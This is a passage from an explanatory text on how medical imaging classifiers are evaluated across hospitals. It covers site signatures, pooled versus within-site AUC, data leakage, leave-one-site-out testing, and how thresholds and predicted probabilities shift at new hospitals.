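Testing on data from other hospitals does not reliably reveal that a classifier relies on differences between its data sources either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex in new hospitals as well as in familiar ones. If sick patients are more often X-rayed from the front at every hospital, a classifier that relies on beam direction will keep some of its performance at new ones.

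### Site signatures in tissue slides

Pathology has a similar problem, because laboratories differ in how they preserve, stain and scan tissue. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) studied more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American archive of tumour slides from many hospitals. A network could identify which hospital had submitted a slide, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer. With standard methods for evening out the slides' colours, the AUCs fell but stayed above 0.85.

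The hospitals also differed in their patients' ancestry, tumour stage, survival and other features, so a network could use the hospital to predict any of these. To measure this effect, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours, splitting the slides in two ways. They first split the slides at random, so the same hospitals appeared in both the training and test sets. They then split them by hospital, so each hospital's slides were all in the same set.

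Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. The networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features that they could predict under the random split. The largest losses were for features with no obvious trace in the tissue. The AUC for predicting the ancestry of breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is no better than guessing. The networks predicted tumour grade in head and neck cancer, which pathologists judge from the same slides, as well as before.

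The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer group where most patients had African ancestry. With the random split, the networks wrongly assigned African ancestry to its patients of European ancestry more often than they did when the hospitals were kept apart. The networks had apparently linked the laboratory's staining to the ancestry of most of its patients. Only three of the 20 Chicago patients had European ancestry, so this example illustrates the problem but is too small to measure it reliably.

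Training and testing on different hospitals stops a network from learning the prevalence at the hospitals in its test set. The result is still not a within-site AUC, because each of Howard and colleagues' test sets contained several hospitals and therefore many cross-site pairs. Pooling also raised the Mount Sinai network's AUC, even though its training data included no NIH or Indiana images.

### Do newer models still carry the hospital's signature?

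Many recent medical classifiers start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge number of images, which are usually not labeled with diagnoses. Developers then train a small classifier on these features. Even when the foundation model was trained on images from many laboratories, its features may still reflect the differences between them.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small image patches from five centres and five types of cancer. With features from the model Phikon-v2, a simple classifier named the right centre for 99.3% of the patches and the right cancer for 83%. They also looked at the 50 patches that each model treated as most similar to a given patch, and divided the number with the same cancer by the number from the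 same centre. Only one model, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. For Phikon-v2 it was 0.74, meaning that patches from the same centre resembled each other more than patches of the same cancer did.

In this experiment, the signature caused mistakes. When a classifier confused breast and colon cancer, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, a fifth would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of slides for each available combination of centre and cancer, so knowing the centre gave little help in guessing the cancer. If one centre had supplied most of the colon cancers in the test set, the same signature could have raised the measured accuracy.

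Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a classifier that identified with near-perfect accuracy which of the main public collections a chest X-ray came from. Diagnostic networks trained on one collection did much worse on the others, especially by AUPRC and F1. Both measures also change with prevalence, so some of the drop may not reflect a loss of diagnostic ability.

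By 2026, researchers could reduce the hospital signature considerably. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that extra training raised the average score of ten pathology models from 0.72 to 0.87 on PathoROB, which measures how far biology outweighs the medical centre in a model's features. It reports no loss of performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also found that every model improved, most to nearly 0.9, though tissue classes were slightly less well separated on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites a method that lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but warns that removing information about the hospital may also remove information that doctors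 need.

The review also distinguishes the information in a model's features from the information a classifier uses, since a classifier could give no weight to features that identify the hospital. Researchers can test whether a classifier uses such features by scanning the same slide on two machines and checking whether the prediction changes. Even if a classifier does use the hospital's identity, this doesn't raise its AUC on cross-site pairs, on average, when every hospital in the test set has the same disease prevalence.

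### When pooling lowers the AUC

Pooling can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose the two hospitals from the first example now have equal prevalence, and the classifier ranks patients within each hospital with an AUC of 0.75. Because of the scanner, it still scores everyone from A above everyone from B. Half of the pairs are now cross-site. The classifier ranks half of those correctly, because the diseased patient comes from A, and the other half incorrectly. The pooled AUC is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, even though the AUC within each hospital is 0.75.

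The loss is greater if the scores are higher where the disease is rarer. With the original prevalences of 40% and 10%, a classifier that scored all of B's patients above all of A's would have a pooled AUC of 0.44 × 0.75 + 0.08 = 0.41. Anyone who saw only this figure would conclude that the classifier was worse than guessing. Differences between scanners rarely separate the hospitals' scores so completely, but a smaller shift also lowers the pooled AUC, though by less.

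A network that has learned to associate certain stains with a gene change will do worse than chance if the association is reversed in the test hospitals. This could explain why some AUCs in Howard and colleagues' study fell below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. When they trained and tested the network on different hospitals, the AUC for detecting a rearranged gene called *ALK* fell from 0.678 to 0.404 in one type of lung cancer and from 0.637 to 0.417 in another. However, they point out that some of the gene changes they studied were rare, so chance may also be responsible.

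### Measuring performance within sites

The simplest remedy is to report each hospital's AUC separately, along with its numbers of diseased and non-diseased patients. A doctor can then look for the hospital most like their own. Howard and colleagues similarly ask authors to report how the outcome varies between sites.

To report a single figure, researchers can average the hospitals' AUCs. Weighting each one by its number of same-site pairs gives the within-site AUC defined above. The biostatisticians Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe proposed a related method, the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which compares each diseased patient only with non-diseased patients who share some characteristic, in this case the hospital. To calculate the area under this curve, researchers find, for each diseased patient, the share of non-diseased patients at the same hospital who have lower scores, and then average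 these shares. This weights each hospital's AUC by its number of diseased patients. To plot each point on the curve, they set each hospital's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, and then measure sensitivity across all the diseased patients.

For Zech and colleagues' joint network, the results are as follows.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.931 |
| Average weighted by same-site pairs | 0.786 |
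| Average weighted by diseased patients (Janes and Pepe) | 0.799 |
| Simple average of the two hospitals | 0.769 |

The choice of weights changes the answer by 0.03 at most, while pooling raises it by more than 0.13.

If a paper gives only the pooled AUC and the number of cases at each hospital, readers can still calculate the lowest possible within-site AUC by assuming that the classifier ranked every cross-site pair correctly. For the joint network, that would be (0.931 − 0.753) / 0.247 = 0.72. They can also calculate the AUC from using only the hospital's identity to predict disease, and a pooled AUC of 0.93 is much less impressive if that baseline is 0.86.

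The pooled AUC is the right measure for some uses. For example, a central service that reads X-rays for several hospitals and puts the most urgent first in one queue has to rank patients from different hospitals against each other, and the prevalence at each hospital helps it do so. Prevalence doesn't help a doctor rank patients within one hospital, because it is the same for all of them.

Within-site AUCs are less precise because they use fewer pairs of positive and negative cases. The joint network's 95% confidence interval was 0.927 to 0.936 on the pooled test set but 0.703 to 0.762 at NIH, which had about 265 pneumonia images. The narrower interval is no reason to prefer the pooled AUC, which includes comparisons between patients at different hospitals that a doctor in one hospital never makes.

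A single hospital can also contain several data sources. The hip fracture model described earlier, for example, seems to have relied partly on the scanner used and the urgency of the X-ray. If disease prevalence differs widely between departments or machines within a hospital, researchers can treat each one as a separate site.

None of these methods works if each hospital in the test set contributed only diseased or only non-diseased patients, because no hospital then has both kinds of patient to pair when calculating an AUC. The developers would have to collect both kinds from the same hospitals, as the researchers at Henry Ford did.

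## How the share of outside-site data hides or reveals a loss of accuracy

A pooled AUC, which is calculated from pairs of patients, can be higher than the AUC at every hospital in the test set. Pooled sensitivity and specificity are calculated from individual patients, so each is a weighted average of the hospitals' figures and lies between the lowest and the highest. They can still hide poor performance at a hospital that supplied few of the cases.

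Suppose a test set has 900 patients from hospitals that also supplied training data, and 100 from an outside hospital.

| | Diseased | Flagged | Sensitivity | Non-diseased | Cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 190 | 175 | 0.92 | 710 | 639 | 0.90 |
| Outside | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 90 | 72 | 0.80 |
| Pooled | 200 | 182 | 0.91 | 800 | 711 | 0.89 |

The pooled figures look almost the same as the internal ones. If v is the outside hospital's share of the diseased patients, then

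Pooled sensitivity = v × outside sensitivity + (1 − v) × internal sensitivity.

Pooled specificity follows the same formula, with the outside share of the non-diseased patients as the weight. Outside patients make up 10% of the test set, but 5% of the diseased patients (10 out of 200) and 11% of the non-diseased patients (90 out of 800). The 22-point loss in sensitivity at outside sites therefore lowers the pooled figure by only 0.05 × 22 = 1.1 points. Even if the classifier had missed all ten outside cases, pooled sensitivity would still be 0.875. With the original 22-point loss, pooled sensitivity would be 0.81 if half of the diseased patients had come from outside.

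Reporting the outside hospital's results separately reveals the loss, but not its size. The classifier detected 7 of the 10 cases there, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.35 to 0.93, which includes the internal figure of 0.92. Its specificity there was measured on 90 people without the disease, and the interval, 0.70 to 0.88, excludes the internal figure of 0.90. This test set therefore gives fair evidence that the classifier raises more false alarms at the outside hospital, but very little evidence about whether it misses more cases there.

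The number of outside patients is a poor guide to v when the outside site has few cases. A screening clinic with a prevalence of 0.5% could supply 1,000 of the 2,000 patients in a test set but only 5 of the 200 who have the disease. If none of the outside patients has the disease, v is zero and the pooled sensitivity gives no information about sensitivity at other hospitals, although the developers can truthfully call the test set multi-centre.

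The test set for UUSIC25, a 2025 competition for ultrasound AI, mixed images from inside and outside the training sites. In *Diagnostic Performance of Universal-Learning Ultrasound AI Across Multiple Organs and Tasks*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) report that 512 of its 2,479 images (21%) came from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, which contributed nothing to training. The rest came from two Chinese hospitals that had also supplied about 1,600 training images. The organizers chose this mix to imitate a hospital that adapts a program with some of its own data, but they still call the test set "fully independent". They report results separately by source for one task, sorting breast cancers into molecular subtypes, in which the winning program had an AUC of 0.571 on the Chinese images and 0.508 on the Dutch ones. They present this as a failure to generalize, but the intervals overlap, and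 the AUC on the Chinese images was already so close to chance (0.5) that it had little room to fall.

Keeping the outside-site data separate and including many patients avoids most of these problems. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a program that detects a weakly pumping heart. Its developers reserved three of ten clinical sites for testing, with 4,092 patients, of whom 357 had the condition. With 357 cases, a sensitivity near 0.80 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. Prevalence was 8.7% in both the internal and outside sets, so it could not explain a difference in PPV between them.

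### Degrees of independence

Authors use the word "external" for test sets that differ from the training data to very different degrees.

| Test data | What is new | What often stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of pooled data from several hospitals | Patients, if developers split by patient | Hospitals, scanners, period |
| Later period at the same hospitals | Time | Hospitals, most equipment and routines |
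| New device at the same hospital | Equipment | Patients, doctors, labelling |
| New hospital in the same network or region | Site and staff | Protocols, labelling rules |
| New hospital elsewhere | Nearly everything | Sometimes the public images behind both data sets |

A random split is still an internal test, however many hospitals contribute data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a scenario with three centres. Accuracy is 93% when every centre appears in both the training and test data. When each centre in turn is left out of training, accuracy is 89%, 80% and 61%, an average of 76.7%.

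Splitting by patient does not change this. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) examined recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease walking. Every site had used the same equipment models, software and staff training. But site and diagnosis were so closely linked that a good pooled AUC could not show whether a classifier had recognized the disease or the site, even when no participant appeared in both the training and test data.

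New hospitals can also have much in common with the training hospitals. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* left out each of seven Chinese hospitals in turn, and the average AUC for identifying respiratory infections fell from 0.770 to 0.684. All seven are in Sichuan and follow one surveillance protocol, so the study calls its test "quasi-external". The fall might be larger at a hospital in another province. The three reserved sites in the heart-function study likewise belong to the same three health systems as the training sites.

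Changing only the equipment is a weaker test than changing the hospital. *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) found that a model trained at one site did much worse on outside recordings, many of them made with a differently shaped probe. Its performance was still far below its original-site level on just the outside recordings made with the familiar type of probe.

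### Duplicates, shared patients and recycled images

A test set can also be less independent than its label implies because it shares images or patients with the training data. The most obvious overlap is the same image in both sets, while two different images of the same patient are harder to notice. Shahzad, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*, point out that a fertility patient often has several treatment cycles. If some cycles are in the training set and others are in the test set, developers are testing the model on women whose data it was trained on.

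Developers often oversample diseased cases, copying them so that a model sees both classes equally often during training. This does no harm if they have already set the test set aside, but oversampling before the split can put copies of the same image in both sets. Suppose they copy every diseased image so that each appears five times, then hold back a random fifth of all images for testing. The chance that a diseased test image's four other copies are all in the test set too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so almost every diseased test image has a copy in the training set. A model that memorizes its training images would have nearly perfect sensitivity, but the duplicates would not raise its specificity.

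*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of brain MRI images for overlap between the training and test sets. Many papers report accuracies above 98% on these collections. In the most widely used one, 460 of the 1,600 test images (29%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. In the second, 22% of the test images were exact copies of training files.

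The collections also overlapped. The largest contains 83% of the images in the second, which was one of its sources. Researchers who train on the largest and report "external validation" on the second are therefore testing mostly on training images. Removing the shared images leaves only 559 of the second collection's 3,264. Even these come from a source that also supplied training images, so they are a weak substitute for images from a new hospital.

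Neither collection records which patient each image came from, but the auditors traced 201 test images to an earlier release that does. Of these, 192 came from patients who also had images in the training set. The earlier release has 3,064 images from 233 people, about 13 each, so a random split of the images almost inevitably puts images of the same person in both the training and test sets.

The scores hardly changed when the auditors removed the 460 duplicates. Across nine networks, balanced accuracy rose by 0.009 on average, and the best network scored 0.950 both before and after. If a network had classified every duplicate correctly and 90% of the other images, removing the duplicates would have lowered its accuracy from 93% to 90%. The auditors suggest that the networks had not memorized individual images, that the duplicates were no easier than the rest, or that the task was too easy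 for memorization to help. They could not determine whether the duplicates were easier, because two models that had never trained on these collections produced conflicting results. The one built for medical images did better on the duplicates, and the general-purpose one did worse.

A stable score after removing duplicates does not make the test set sound, because the shared patients remain and the images without a tumour still come from a different source than those with one. A simple program that read only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, while the best network scored 0.989. The networks were not given the file properties, but the pixels may also contain traces of the source.

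Leakage does inflate scores in other data. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (Rahman and Bagci, 2026) cites a study of brain scans in which splitting by patient instead of by image changed accuracy by tens of percentage points. Nobody can tell from the amount of overlap alone how much leakage has raised a score.

Researchers can also make a test set less independent by redrawing it. A well-known collection of children's chest X-rays comes with an official test set, but some teams merge all the images and split them again. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, trained a program on file properties alone, as in the brain-tumour audit. Its balanced accuracy in identifying pneumonia was 0.992 on held-back parts of the training images but 0.496, no better than guessing, on the official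 test set. In the training images, the healthy and sick children's files must have differed in some way that does not carry over to the official test set. A new random split of the merged images would put that difference into the test set.

Published results fit this explanation. One team that merged the images reported an accuracy of 98.8%, while a strong network in the audit reached 85.8% on the official test set. These results came from different models and thresholds, so the split may not account for the whole gap. The audit also does not prove that any network used the telltale difference.

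### How far performance falls

The best-known estimate for radiology comes from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), which compared the results of 86 algorithms on internal and outside data. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, 70 of them (81%) did worse on outside data, including 21 (24%) that did substantially worse. Algorithms developed on larger data sets, or on data from more hospitals, did not hold up significantly better. Yu and colleagues could not calculate an average loss because the studies covered very different diseases and used very different measures.

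Recent reviews mostly find that accuracy falls on outside data, but they agree less on how much. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that all six of its models did worse on outside data, often with the largest drop in specificity. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reports a pooled sensitivity of 0.77 in internal tests and 0.73 in outside ones, a difference well within the margin of error. In the fertility review, models with only internal tests had an average AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.756 for those tested on data from a later period or another centre, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

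*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) found an average AUC of 0.86 across 451 studies, and the same average across the 241 that had tested their models at another site or in a later period. But this compares different studies, and teams that obtained outside data may have had easier tasks or better models, which would hide a loss of accuracy. Comparing the same model on internal and outside data, as Yu and colleagues did, gives better evidence.

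Averages also hide wide variation between studies. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists the results of individual studies. A brain-imaging model's accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% on scans from another hospital, while a voice model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A handwriting model had a balanced accuracy of about 82%, but only 38% to 65% on languages it had not been trained on.

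When Rafferty and Rajan tested chest X-ray networks across public collections, the size of the loss in accuracy depended more on which two collections they paired than on which network they used.

Kutlu and Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, show the same thing with heart sounds. They trained eleven classifiers to detect murmurs in recordings from children, then tested them on two outside collections. One combined several databases of recordings, mostly from adults, made with different equipment. The other contained 1,000 recordings made under one protocol, with 200 from normal hearts and 200 from each of four valve conditions.

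| Model | AUC on the children's recordings | AUC on the mixed collection | AUC on the tidy collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.806 |
| PCG-MambaConformer | 0.862 | 0.601 | 0.985 |

The second model seems to lose most of its ability in one outside test and to become almost perfect in the other. A reader who saw only the results from the mixed collection would prefer the first model, while one who saw only those from the tidy collection would prefer the second. No model had an AUC above 0.738 on the mixed collection.

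The tidy collection seems easy for some models regardless of their training data. When Kutlu and Çolak retrained these two models on the mixed collection, the models scored 0.926 and 0.942 on the tidy collection, but only 0.677 and 0.612 on the children's data. Even in the tidy collection, results depended on the disease. CNN-BiLSTM detected 92.5% of cases of a narrowed aortic valve, which causes a loud murmur, but only 5.5% of cases of mitral valve prolapse, which often causes only a click.

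The gap between internal and outside results also depends on which recordings the internal data includes. For 131 of the children's recordings, the experts could not rule out a murmur. When Kutlu and Çolak left these out and retrained the second model, its internal AUC rose from 0.862 to 0.948, but its AUC fell to 0.893 on the tidy collection and 0.447 on the mixed one.

### Leaving out one site at a time

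Developers with data from several hospitals can use each one in turn as the outside site. In leave-one-site-out testing, they train a model on all the hospitals except one, test it on that one, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* describes the same idea under the name internal-external cross-validation.

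In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024), Leinonen, Wong and colleagues measured how well cross-validation predicts performance at a new source. They used 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, labelled for 16 diagnoses and for normal rhythm. They set one source aside as the "new" one and estimated performance from the other four in two ways. For the first estimate, they mixed the four sources, split the recordings at random into four parts, and tested on each part in turn. For the second, they left out one whole source at a time and tested on it. They then trained a model on all four sources, tested it on the fifth, and compared the result with both estimates. They repeated this with each source as the new one.

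| Model | Average error, mixed sources | Average error, one source left out | Typical error, mixed sources | Typical error, one source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

A positive average error means that the estimate was higher than the AUC at the new source. Mixing the sources overstated the AUC by 0.04 to 0.11. Leaving one source out gave estimates that were nearly right on average, though a single estimate could still be far off. The root-mean-square error, in which overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, was much lower for XGBoost when a source was left out, but barely lower for the transformer.

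Leaving a source out can make a model look slightly worse than it is, because each test model is trained on three sources and the final one on four. The mixed estimates may also be too high, because some patients had several ECGs and most of the data lacked patient identifiers, so a random split could put the same person on both sides. The sources also used different labelling standards, so part of the loss at a new source may reflect disagreement about the labels.

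Developers usually train the model they release on data from every hospital in their dataset, which leaves no outside hospital to test it on. Leave-one-site-out testing measures the accuracy of other models built the same way, so it estimates the released model's accuracy only indirectly.

### What to expect at the next hospital

Separate results for each hospital show how much performance varies between them. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, a study of dialysis patients at four centres, reports AUCs of 0.462, 0.628, 0.773 and 0.789 when each centre was left out in turn. A team with access to only one centre could have published any of these figures, depending on the centre. Each centre had 100 patients or fewer, so some of the spread is due to chance.

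A prediction interval summarizes such results for somebody at a hospital that was not in the study. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average across hospitals. A prediction interval shows the range in which the result at one more hospital of the same kind is likely to fall. Shahzad and colleagues give the usual formula:

95% prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

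Here τ is the standard deviation of true performance between sites, SE is the standard error of the average, and t comes from the t distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are sites. (For an AUC, researchers normally calculate the interval on the log-odds scale and convert it back.)

Suppose five hospitals have an average AUC of 0.80, with τ = 0.04 and SE = 0.02. Without the log-odds step, the confidence interval is 0.74 to 0.86 and the prediction interval is 0.66 to 0.94. With fifty hospitals and the same τ, the confidence interval narrows to 0.79 to 0.81, but the prediction interval only narrows to 0.72 to 0.88. It stays wide because adding hospitals improves the estimate of the average without reducing the variation between hospitals.

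In the neurosurgery review, the confidence interval for the average AUC is 0.85 to 0.86 and the prediction interval is 0.68 to 0.94. For the fertility models tested on data from a later period or another centre, the average AUC is 0.756 and the prediction interval is 0.546 (hardly better than guessing) to 0.889. Both prediction intervals combine different models, so they are probably wider than the interval for one model tested at many hospitals.

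### When the outside test is easier

A good result at another hospital can come from easy cases. In Yu and colleagues' review, the algorithm that improved most on outside data was tested there on very straightforward breast ultrasound images. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes an eye tumour model whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at another clinic. This review suggests that the two groups of patients may have differed in how often the disease progressed.

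Similar clinics can also make the loss look small. Rahman and Bagci trained a network on dental X-rays from one clinic in Bangladesh and tested it on X-rays from another, then did the reverse. The average F1 score across the four classes fell by only 0.008. But both clinics used the same X-ray unit and sensor, and the dataset's creators had excluded blurred images and overlapping teeth. In one direction, the network found 88% of the decayed teeth, compared with 94% in the internal test, although this figure varied a great deal between training runs. The other three classes were easier and kept the average high.

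A poor outside result can be equally misleading if the outside patients are unlike the patients doctors will use the classifier on. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes measuring performance separately on the outside patients who most resemble the target population. In its experiments, prediction error was higher for patients less similar to those in the development data. Some of the gap between internal and outside results may therefore reflect a different mix of patients, and a hospital whose mix is like that in the development data may not see the same loss.

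### Testing at the hospital that will use the classifier

A hospital deciding whether to buy a classifier mainly needs to know how well it performs on the hospital's own patients. Youssef and colleagues, cited by Rahman and Bagci, argue that passing one outside test does not show that a model works generally, so hospitals should repeat the test wherever they install the model.

*The Challenge Dataset*, by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, describes a 2022 test of a program for flagging abnormal chest X-rays at a community health system in Ontario. Of the 410 X-rays, 250 were selected at random and the other 160 were difficult or important cases, such as poor-quality images and urgent findings. The developer had reported a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.93. The local test found a gap of 20.7% in sensitivity and 10.5% in specificity, and the gap in sensitivity was 43.4% on critical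 findings. The random images give the fairer comparison with the developer's figures, because the other cases were chosen to make the test harder.

The researchers also calculated how many diseased cases a hospital needs in a local test to have an 80% chance of confirming a minimum sensitivity, assuming the reported sensitivity is correct.

| Reported sensitivity | Minimum to confirm | Diseased cases needed |
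|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 68 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 94 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 304 |

The same method requires 12 diseased cases to confirm that a reported sensitivity of 0.90 is above even 0.55, and the outside hospital in the opening example supplied fewer.

The 410 images were about 1% of the X-rays the health system takes in a year. Around half of the X-rays there are abnormal, so finding enough abnormal ones was easy. For a rare disease, a hospital would probably have to search its archive for known cases and make sure they are as varied as the cases its doctors normally see.

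## Why thresholds and predicted probabilities fail to carry over

To decide who needs a biopsy, a hospital needs a threshold or an accurate predicted probability rather than an AUC. Developers fit both to the class ratio and the hospitals in their own data, so both can fail on other data even when the AUC stays the same.

In the earlier example with seven patients, the highest score was 0.9, the AUC was 0.92, and a threshold of 0.5 found two of the three diseased patients. Suppose a new scanner produces paler images, and the classifier gives every patient half the score. The order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.92, but the highest score is now 0.45 and the threshold flags nobody. Any change to the scores that keeps their order leaves the ROC curve the same (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023, *The curious case of the test set AUROC*). A high AUC on two data sets therefore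 doesn't show that one threshold suits both.

If only the prevalence changes, sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold stay the same, but the predicted probabilities become wrong and the threshold may no longer be sensible. A simple formula corrects the probabilities for a new prevalence, but not for a new scanner.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

The odds form of Bayes' rule, used earlier to calculate PPV, also works for a single patient's image, x:

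Odds of disease given x = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x given disease) / P(x given no disease)]

The second factor compares how often such an image occurs among diseased and non-diseased patients, and it doesn't involve the prevalence π. To adapt a prediction to a new population, it is enough to replace the first factor:

New odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same rule for any number of classes.

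Suppose a classifier calibrated on a balanced set gives a patient a probability of 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic with 2% prevalence, the prevalence odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the patient's odds become 4 to 49, a probability of about 0.075.

| Prediction on the balanced scale | Corrected for 2% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.075 |
| 0.845 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |

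A clinic that wants to act only when disease is more likely than not must therefore set its cut-off for the uncorrected predictions at 0.98. Surgeons who operate at a risk of 10%, as in the ovarian tumour example, would need a cut-off of 0.845. If they used 0.10 instead, they would operate on patients whose true risk was as low as about 0.2%.

The old prevalence in the formula is the one built into the predictions, which may differ from the prevalence in the test set. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a classifier's probabilities depend on the class ratio of its training data or, if the developers weighted the classes during training, on those weights. A reader who doesn't know how the developers balanced the classes can't apply the correction with confidence.

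The correction also preserves any error in the original prediction, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the error stays the same size in log-odds. If the 0.80 should have been 0.90, the corrected figure should have been 0.155, about twice the 0.075 the formula gives.

### When the classes look different

The formula assumes that diseased patients' scores have the same distribution in the balanced set and the clinic, and that non-diseased patients' scores do too. A change of spectrum breaks this assumption. Suppose 20% of the diseased patients and 5% of the non-diseased patients in the balanced set score about 0.80, a ratio of 4 to 1. The clinic sees more patients with conditions that resemble the disease, so 10% of its non-diseased patients get this score. The ratio is now 2 to 1, and the true probability at 2% prevalence is 0.039, about half what the formula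 gives. If the clinic's diseased patients also have earlier disease, and only 10% of them score about 0.80, the ratio is 1 to 1, and a patient with this score is no more likely to have the disease than the prevalence of 0.02.

Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, tested the correction at real hospitals. Their models predict, before laboratory results arrive, whether bacteria will resist an antibiotic. They trained the models on three of four American medical centres, applied them to the fourth, and adjusted the predictions to its resistance rate. In the five cases where resistance differed from the training data by at least 3 percentage points, the correction reduced the average expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates) from 0.061 to 0.037, though it increased the error in one of the five.

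In a simulation with a local resistance rate of 40%, the median error fell much further, from 0.20 to 0.06. But the researchers created that rate by resampling, which kept the scores within each class the same, so the formula's assumption held by design. The gains at the real centres are a better guide, though they may also be optimistic, because the researchers used each centre's actual resistance rate and a hospital would have to estimate its rate from past records.

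### Thirty tasks with a changed class ratio

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of prevalence on a much wider range of problems. They trained networks for 30 public medical tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy, MRI and microscopy. For each task, they used a class-balanced test set to represent the development setting and a separate 30% of the images to represent clinical use. They sampled the clinical-use images at class ratios from 1:1 to 10:1.

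Calibration generally got worse as the class ratio moved away from balance. Temperature scaling, a popular remedy that divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, did not solve the problem. For a yes-or-no classifier, the raw output is in effect the log-odds, and a prediction of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. Dividing zero by any number gives zero, so the prediction stays at 0.5 even when the right answer, at 2% prevalence, is 0.02. The researchers therefore added an offset and weighted the calibration data to match the new prevalence, which kept the calibration error close to zero up to a ratio of 10 to 1. This method still worked when they made the prevalence estimates slightly wrong.

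On the 24 tasks with two classes, recalibration reduced wrong decisions by an average of 25%. Thresholds tuned on the balanced set were no longer optimal at other class ratios. Few developers seem to check for this. Of 53 papers that used the same data sets, only one mentioned recalibration, and about three quarters did not say how scores were turned into decisions.

The 25% figure gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. When disease becomes rarer, the correction lowers every predicted probability of disease, which reduces false alarms but causes more missed cases. The experiment drew both sets of images from the same source, so each class looked the same in both. It therefore shows what recalibration can do when only prevalence differs, and Godau and colleagues still recommend testing on real data from the new site.

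*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), the journal article that followed, again covers 30 tasks. It adds that developers can estimate the new prevalence accurately from the data, and its method also needs no labelled images from the new site.

### One locked threshold at several hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the NIH chest X-rays, set a threshold for each finding, and applied the networks and thresholds unchanged to images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Sensitivity changed far more than AUC. The average AUC of one network, DenseNet-121, fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. (The NIH figures differ because each comparison uses the findings that the two data sets share.)

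| Network and finding | New site | Sensitivity at NIH | Sensitivity at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, fluid in the lungs (oedema) | Stanford | 0.424 | 0.008 |
| DenseNet-121, enlarged heart | Stanford | 0.409 | 0.136 |
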